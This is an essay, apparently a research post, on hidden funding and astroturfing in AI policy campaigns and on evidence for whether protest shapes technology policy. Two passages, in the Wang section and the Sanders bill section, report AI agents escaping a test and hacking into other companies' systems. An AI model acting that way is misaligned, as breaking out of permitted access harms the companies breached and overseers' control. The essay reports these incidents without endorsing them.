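Astroturfing can influence people who don't notice it. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* describes an experiment in which Charles Cho and colleagues built mock astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming and tested them on more than 200 students. Those who used the astroturf sites became less certain about what causes global warming. However, the two kinds of site argued for different conclusions, so the arguments may have mattered more than the disguise.

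*The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity* (Lock and Seele, 2017) uses a real Swiss case to examine what happens after astroturfing is exposed. Before a 2013 referendum on executive pay, a public relations agency working for the main business federation tried to hire students to post comments under false names, posing as "critical citizens". The federation denied any involvement.

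The researchers changed the names and gave German business students one of two versions to read. One described the fake comments, and the other described a pro-business student association joining forces with the federation. On a seven-point scale, students rated their trust in the organization at 2.82 in the astroturfing version and 3.58 in the grassroots version, a large difference of about four-fifths of a standard deviation. The difference in perceived authenticity (3.30 versus 3.74) fell just short of statistical significance.

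The study had only 82 usable answers. Paying students to lie is also much worse than failing to name a donor, so a real group with a secret backer would probably lose less trust.

Even the grassroots version scored below the middle of the scale. Lock and Seele suggest that people may have transferred their distrust of fake campaigns to real ones. Students who thought fake campaigns were common trusted the organizations less, but general cynicism might well explain both opinions. Each student read about only one organization, so the experiment can't show whether exposing one group harms another.

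There is still good reason to expect such harm, because the legislator can't tell whether a march is genuine and so has to discount even those that are. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her constituents care strongly about AI, and that a large march is 30% likely if they care and 10% likely if they don't. Seeing one raises her estimate to 56%. Then she learns that sponsors sometimes stage marches, which adds ten percentage points to the chance of seeing one whether or not anybody cares. A march is now only twice as likely if her constituents care (40% against 20%), so seeing one raises her estimate to just 46%. If staged marches add 30 points, her estimate reaches only 39%.

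### Telling a grant from a front group

Nearly every campaign with an office has funders. A grant to a group with its own members and aims helps it do more of what it already wanted to do. In a front group, the sponsor chooses the aim and then looks for people to voice it. Outsiders can't observe the conversations between a group and its funder, but they can ask a few questions that independent groups and front groups would usually answer differently.

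| Question | Answer that suggests a front group | PauseAI | Irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the demand? | The sponsor, before there were members | Its founder, about two years before its big grant | The organizers who launched it, perhaps within another nonprofit |
| Who can dismiss the leaders? | The sponsor | A board that includes the founder | Not stated on its home page |
| Do members pay? | No, one sponsor pays for everything | More than 100 do in France | It asks the public for donations |
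| Does it publish its funding? | No | It announced its largest funder's grant | Its home and privacy pages name no donors |

PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. PauseAI announced the grant itself, saying that it would hire for four paid positions and that its goal was the same as in 2023. The institute had influenced PauseAI well before funding it, by publishing the open letter that gave the group its name. But the grant doesn't explain why Joep Meindertsma agreed with the letter, which more than 30,000 other people had signed.

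In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes published an appeal for donations, which is also evidence against PauseAI being a front. A sponsor that depended on a fake movement would probably not let it run short of money mid-campaign.

Funders can shape a movement without giving orders by deciding which groups have the money to grow. In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations mostly began funding the American civil rights movement after protest had already spread, and that their money favored professional organizations over local ones. If the Future of Life Institute prefers to fund lawful groups over groups that block doors, the lawful groups will have more staff.

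Paying members make a group less dependent on any one funder, but often only slightly. If 100 members of PauseAI's French chapter each paid €30 a year, they would raise €3,000, far less than a year's salary. Their dues are better evidence that they feel part of the group than that they could sustain it.

ControlAI's sponsored videos are closer to advertising than to astroturfing, because viewers who know that Hank Green's channel was paid can take that into account. The Philadelphia Inquirer identifies ControlAI as the sponsor but doesn't say who funds ControlAI. The same article reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other content about AI safety, and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. A separate fellowship required online creators to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society. If creators hid such arrangements,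 their followers could mistake paid messages for independent opinions.

### Who pays for Irreplaceable?

On its home page, Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" of "everyday Americans", and it doesn't publicly identify its main backers. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) found that the group's privacy page mentions an education fund and an action fund but no donors. The group was offering organizers $2,000 a week to recruit student leaders, build political partnerships and run a program for online creators, with each organizer covering about a dozen campuses.

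One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. In August 2026 the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated at the center. This is better evidence of a connection than an opponent's accusation, because the founder was proudly introducing the strategist to supporters. It doesn't establish that the center funds the campaign or decides its message.

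Wise also quotes a skeptic who calls the campaign astroturfing, and brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who once supported effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence of who funds Irreplaceable. The salaries don't show that its protesters were fake either, because trade unions also pay organizers, and students still decide for themselves whether to leave class when a paid organizer persuades them.

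The missing names matter more because Irreplaceable talks mainly about jobs, children and electricity bills, and puts preventing AI that threatens human existence last among its three aims. If most of its money came from people chiefly worried about extinction, a nurse who joined to protect her job might want to know. She might be happy to work with them, but she can't decide that without being told.

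### OpenAI's subpoenas and the Musk theory

In 2025, suspicion about hidden funding led OpenAI to subpoena Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticized it, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025). OpenAI demanded their communications about Elon Musk, who was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. A sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home.

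Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed the company's restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, so he had some reason to ask. But the restructuring was public news, and groups that worry about AI companies would probably have objected to it at about the same time even if Musk had not been involved.

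OpenAI also asked Encode about its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, which is much harder to connect to Musk's lawsuit. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety nonprofit, thought the company wanted to silence its critics. He pointed out that many of them also criticize xAI, Musk's AI company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by speaking up.

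Musk's link to PauseAI is weak. In 2015, eight years before PauseAI existed, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later became PauseAI's largest funder. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute far more in 2021. PauseAI's proposed treaty would also stop xAI, Musk's company, from training stronger models, so it would be odd for him to fund the group.

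The subpoenas may have made the groups more cautious and therefore harder to trust. Many nonprofit leaders, fearing retaliation, would speak to Zeff only anonymously. People who already suspect a conspiracy can take that anonymity as confirmation.

### The industry's own campaigns

Leading the Future, the AI industry's biggest political campaign, discloses much of its funding. It is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but must report their donors. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and Transformer lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. Its stated aim is to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't.

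Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $10 million against Katie Porter's unsuccessful 2024 Senate campaign in California, according to Fortune (2025). One of Leading the Future's leaders is also Fairshake's spokesman. Politicians may dislike this kind of pressure, but they can find out who is applying it.

Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, campaigns for federal rather than state regulation. It doesn't have to name its donors because it is a nonprofit, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers have likely taken money to promote a series of articles, many of which defended the industry or attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't mention a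 sponsor, but one was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI.

In April 2026 "Michael Chen", a reporter for an anonymous news site called *The Wire by Acutus*, emailed Encode for comment, but there was no sign that he existed. According to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, detection software classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. Some of the site's articles attacked critics of the AI industry. Model Republic links the site to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future, but says only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding it.

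In 2022 The Washington Post revealed that Targeted Victory, working for Facebook's owner Meta, had helped place letters attacking TikTok in local newspapers, including one from a concerned new parent. The letters didn't mention Meta. This makes the Acutus allegation more plausible but doesn't prove it. Model Republic also has a side in the dispute, because it belongs to the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

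Campaigners for AI safety use undisclosed money too. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor regulation, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic announced a $20 million donation that February, but the group doesn't have to name its other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes the group for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without disclosing the donors behind it, while demanding transparency from AI companies. The criticism is more persuasive because it comes from a friendly newsletter, whose publisher is, as Transformer discloses, funded by the Future of Life Institute.

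Tech workers and unions also fund this side, alongside AI companies and foundations. They back the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that had raised about $5 million when Blavity compared it with its opponent, Leading the Future. The Guardrails Alliance could therefore show voters that it had ordinary supporters, but it had only about a twentieth of Leading the Future's money.

### What the accusers can prove

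David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for the same reason, and that critics call this a distraction from growing public concern.

Some critics say safety campaigners want rules that would help Anthropic, in which two of the movement's biggest donors were early investors. Those investments are a conflict of interest. The accusation might be plausible if campaigners wanted a licensing law that only rich companies could afford to obey, but it is less plausible for a Pause, because Anthropic would also have to stop training stronger models.

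Wang (2026) makes the most detailed accusation, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. On 28 July 2026, about 1,300 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the government to slow AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize the letter. Wang traces the nonprofits' leaders and funders to effective altruism and calls the campaign premeditated.

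Some of the links are weak. One of Guidelight's leaders worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022, before he joined Longview. Wang does show that people who share a philosophy also share employers and donors. Those connections would help them organize a letter in a week, but they wouldn't make 1,300 people sign it.

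Other critics look for hidden sponsors behind the opposition to data centers. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) alleges that the left is behind a revolt that looks conservative. Some defenders of the industry also blame foreign money. To prove that, they would need to show that a foreign donor paid and directed the organizers. American law generally requires people who campaign under a foreign government's direction to register, so a proven case could have legal consequences. Neighbors' worries about water and electricity bills can explain their protests without foreign involvement.

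| Accusation | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Musk was behind OpenAI's critics | Encode supported his lawsuit in court | That he funded or directed the critics |
| Effective altruists engineered the calls for a slowdown | Shared donors and employers, and help with an open letter | That they planned it in advance or controlled the signatories |
| Foreign money is behind data center protests | Residents have their own complaints about water and power | That a foreign sponsor paid for and directed the protests |
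| The industry secretly pays influencers | One labeled ad named Build American AI | Who paid for most of the other posts |
| Leading the Future funds a fake news site | The site is anonymous and mostly AI-written, and has links to a firm the network uses | That the network pays for it |

### Naming donors

Encode publishes a list of its financial supporters, and Wang used it to connect the group to effective altruism. Irreplaceable did not name its funders, and Wise used that against it. Opponents can attack a group either way, but a group that doesn't disclose its funders has a weaker defense. Readers of Wang's article can look up Encode's supporters and decide whether they matter, while readers of Wise's can only guess who funds Irreplaceable.

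Publishing donors' names can also hurt them. A foundation can probably survive a hostile article, but an AI company employee who gives $50 to a protest group might lose her job. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The Court relied partly on its 1958 decision protecting the NAACP's membership list.

A group can keep the employee's name private and still answer most of the suspicion, because someone who gives $50 can't direct a campaign. It could name every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of its income, state each one's share and any conditions attached, and leave the rest anonymous. PauseAI has done part of this by announcing its grant from the Future of Life Institute. But a "largest single funder" could provide 15% of a group's money or 80%, and a politician would be right to treat those two cases differently.

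## Whether campaigns have changed technology policy

Donors want to know what their money achieves. Campaigners can usually point to a change that followed their protests, but it might have happened anyway. In September 2026, the news covered AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, people inside the AI companies warned of extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK, and two members of Congress proposed a pause. Any of these could have helped cause the others.

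### What counts as proof

In *Social Protest and Policy Change* (2004), Marco Giugni compared environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He concluded that protest seldom changed policy by itself. It had more effect when the movement had powerful allies or public opinion on its side.

Credit is hard to divide when an outcome depends on several causes together. Suppose a bill will pass only if a senator sponsors it and a large march supports it. If it passes, the senator and the marchers can each truthfully say that it would have failed without them.

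The sociologist Edwin Amenta proposed a stricter test in *When Movements Matter* (2006): a movement that claims influence over a law should be able to show that it changed leaders' plans, the content of the proposal, the votes of uncommitted legislators or the way officials carried out the law. He applied this test to the Townsend Plan, a campaign by older Americans in the 1930s for a pension of $200 a month. The campaign was enormous when Congress created Social Security in 1935, but President Roosevelt had set up the committee that designed the program before the Townsend clubs began to spread, in June 1934. There is better evidence that the campaign later made old-age benefits more generous in some states.

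Researchers also tend to study well-known movements. "The Political Consequences of Social Movements", a 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues, found that most studies showed the largest movements had some influence, but that this research did not establish how much movements matter in general. The success of the civil rights movement therefore doesn't show that a group of 300 marchers would have the same success.

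### Harrison's six cases

Charlie Harrison's work on genetically modified crops was part of a wider study of technologies that people had held back. He was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies nearly always spread and that stopping AI isn't a real option. Suleyman drew mostly on general-purpose technologies such as the printing press. Harrison thought these were a poor comparison because individual tinkerers developed many of them, while a few rich companies are building advanced AI during a contest between the United States and China.

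He looked instead for technologies that had powerful companies or governments behind them and opponents who feared a catastrophe. He also wanted cases where protest, broadly defined to include open letters and public advocacy, might have made a difference. For each outcome, he estimated how many percentage points protest had added to its probability. He spent only two to four hours researching each case except GM crops.

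| Technology | Outcome | Points added by protest, in Harrison's estimate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Harvard called off a test flight in Sweden | 30–60 | An advisory committee was already reviewing the flight |
| Solar geoengineering | British scientists canceled the SPICE experiment | 10–30 | A conflict of interest over a patent |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gave up its Soviet weapons | 5–15 | American money and technical help |
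| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandoned its bomb program | 1–15 | Cost, and doubts that a few bombs would deter anyone |
| Nuclear weapons | Reagan moved toward arms control | 20–40 | Electoral calculation |
| Nuclear weapons | Later arms treaties | 5–15 | Gorbachev's policies |
| Fossil fuels | Britain adopted tougher climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 | Official advisers were already working on a new target |
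| Nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident |
| CFCs (ozone-destroying gases) | American bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 | New scientific findings |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 | The ozone hole, and profitable substitutes |
| GM crops | Europe's moratorium | 30–50 | Mad cow disease |

Harrison originally calculated these figures by subtracting the chance of success without protest from 100%. He revised his post after a reader pointed out that this is correct only if protest guarantees success. If protest raised the chance from 20% to 50%, it added 30 points, but the original method would give 80.

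The Harvard case has the clearest sequence of events. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking Harvard to cancel a balloon flight. The flight would have tested equipment for a later experiment in reflecting sunlight, and wouldn't have released particles. Within weeks the project's advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, and Harvard ended the whole project in 2024. But a university with one experiment is much easier to influence than a company that has built its business on a technology.

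The highest estimate is for Britain's climate policy, but here the timing is weaker evidence of the protesters' influence. The government asked its climate advisers to consider a new target in mid-October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's first big public action. In May 2019, after the group had blocked roads in London, the advisers recommended net zero by 2050. Extinction Rebellion may have sped up the decision, which is most of what Harrison claims, but the government had already started the process.

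All of his cases ended in at least some restraint. They are enough to answer Suleyman, because a few examples can show that restraint is possible, but they can't show how often protest works. If campaigners had opposed 60 technologies and stopped six, someone who studied only those six wouldn't know that protest had failed to stop the other 54.

One of his reasons for optimism is also out of date. In 2023 he argued that individual AI companies had far less money to fight with than the oil majors, because OpenAI was worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Both are now worth many times more.

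### Four countries and their reactors

A tactic that stops a project in one country may achieve nothing in another. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain why in "Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest" (1986) by comparing anti-nuclear movements in four democracies. He asked how easily outsiders could influence policy in each country and how easily its government could carry out its policies.

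| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out its plans? | What the movement had achieved by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A referendum in 1980, after which parliament promised to close all reactors by 2010 |
| United States | Yes | Less so | Stricter rules and long delays, but no national decision to give up nuclear power |
| West Germany | Less so | Less so | Long delays and political deadlock |
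| France | Less so | Yes | Very little |

Protests against nuclear reactors had different outcomes in West Germany and France. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. A court soon halted construction, and the reactor was never built. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched on the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville in France. A police grenade killed one marcher, and the government completed the reactor.

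The protesters' tactics differed, and Kitschelt thought institutions influenced those too, because people are more likely to turn to confrontation when their government ignores them. His study also has only one country for each combination of answers, so any other difference between the countries could explain the results. France, for instance, had little oil or gas of its own and therefore more reason to persist with nuclear power.

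The results have also changed since 1986. Sweden never carried out its promise to phase out nuclear power and still runs reactors, while Germany closed its last three in April 2023. In 1986, Sweden's movement would have seemed much more successful than Germany's.

The most useful lesson for AI may be that campaigns can win by delay when companies need permission to operate. Anti-nuclear groups could do this because a company needs a license to run a reactor, and every hearing or lawsuit costs it money. American AI companies don't need a federal license to train a model, so anyone who wants a pause has to get a new law through Congress, where opponents have many chances to block it.

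### The letter to Google DeepMind

Sixty-three British politicians signed PauseAI UK's August 2025 letter to Google DeepMind. When the letter appeared, TIME reported that the company hadn't let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK presents this as a notable development after its letter.

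The letter may well have helped. It was about this failure, it embarrassed the company in front of politicians who might regulate it, and Google could give early access with little difficulty. However, DeepMind had worked with the institute since 2023, so it may have gone back to its usual practice. The news coverage might have been enough without the signatures, and both sides had more reason to test a more powerful model. With one model before the letter and one after, nobody outside the company can separate these explanations.

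PauseAI UK has better evidence that it influenced what Parliament discussed. In December 2025 it proposed and helped organize a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where debates don't change the law. It sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches, and several MPs who had signed the letter spoke. This passes part of Amenta's test, since the group can show which words its staff wrote.

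An amendment would be a stronger test of the group's influence, because if similar wording ended up in the law, historians could trace it back to its draft. In spring 2026 the group was asking MPs and peers to amend a cybersecurity bill so that officials would tell the AI Security Institute about attacks that use AI in new ways.

### The conference in the European Parliament

PauseAI's meeting in Brussels in February 2026 ended with a public conference inside the European Parliament. The speakers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the parliament; and Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Benifei argued that regulators could extend the act's code of practice to AI that companies use only internally. This matters to campaigners because a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny of its most dangerous model by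 not releasing it.

Some of those who attended then met their own representatives, and PauseAI UK said it hoped to work with Benifei on the idea. The group gained contacts but hasn't claimed to have changed European law. Benifei's presence is weak evidence that PauseAI persuaded him, because he had spent years working on AI regulation before it invited him. If Giugni is right, he would be more useful as an ally than as a convert. But the European Commission had been moving the other way, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying some of the act's rules for high-risk systems.

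### The bill to ban superintelligence

The biggest political step toward what these groups want is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

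The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In late November, Food & Water Watch was still petitioning members of Congress to sponsor the bill (*Congress*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

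The next Congress may be friendlier to a ban on superintelligence, though Trump could still veto one. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that a congresswoman called for a ban after the Democrats' big gains in November's midterm elections.

AI campaigners had been calling for a pause for more than three years, and PauseAI US had been lobbying Congress for one, but Sanders and Casar gave other reasons for acting. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes how agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems, and how scientists had used AI to create new viruses. It also quotes promises by the three companies to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, but doesn't mention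 any protest group. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes an August letter in which Sanders had made much the same case to the heads of the three companies.

The main rival explanation for the bill is therefore that the AI industry alarmed politicians without the campaigns' help. The incidents were serious and public. By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all calling for more government oversight. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act when the bill came out. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Protests are less necessary to convince a senator who hears such warnings from the people building the technology.

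Other politicians' behavior also fits this explanation. Fortune reports that several possible presidential candidates rushed out AI plans in the same weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. They were responding to the same news ahead of an election, and most had no obvious tie to the Pause movement.

The incidents can't explain everything, because Sanders wanted to slow AI down before they happened. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the building of data centers, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In support, they quoted the 2023 open letter, which called on governments to impose a moratorium, and recent remarks by AI company chiefs. So campaigners for a pause did contribute something, but the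 clearest contribution was a letter from a well-connected nonprofit, which famous people signed before PauseAI existed.

Alarming news also doesn't determine what a politician proposes. Newsom chose oversight, while Sanders chose a ban and a pause, which campaigners had already made familiar. Movements may plausibly influence policy by making proposals familiar, but similar wording is poor evidence that they have. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks. A permanent ban on such AI is closer to Stop AI's demand than to PauseAI's, but nobody has suggested that Stop AI wrote the bill.

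Drafts, emails or interviews with the sponsors' staff could settle the question. If an adviser had taken a clause from a campaign group, or if Casar had agreed to sponsor the bill after constituents visited him, the groups would have a strong claim to have influenced it. Public support that came later is much weaker evidence. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition with 1,893 signatures by late September, began a week after the announcement, so it can't have prompted the bill.

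Some safety advocates did not fully back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI had called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The movement may have helped produce the bill, but it hasn't yet united potential supporters behind it.

### Towns that turn data centers away

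Opponents of data centers have won clearer victories. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge proposed data center called Project Blue, which would have used city water. Residents had filled public meetings to oppose it. The same month, St. Charles, Missouri, approved a one-year moratorium on new data centers after a similar campaign.

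The link between protest and result is much more plausible here than in Washington. Council members heard directly from the people who elect them, about one project, shortly before voting on it. In Kitschelt's terms, a town council is open to outsiders and can carry out its decision, because a developer usually needs its permission to build. But councils have their own worries about water, land and electricity, and they might have rejected some projects without any protests.

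Pause campaigners can't take much credit for these votes, which were mostly the work of neighbors. The votes' effect on AI is also uncertain. After Tucson's vote, Project Blue's developer continued the project outside the city with a new design that would use air instead of water for cooling. The residents had protected their water supply, but the data center could still be used to train AI.
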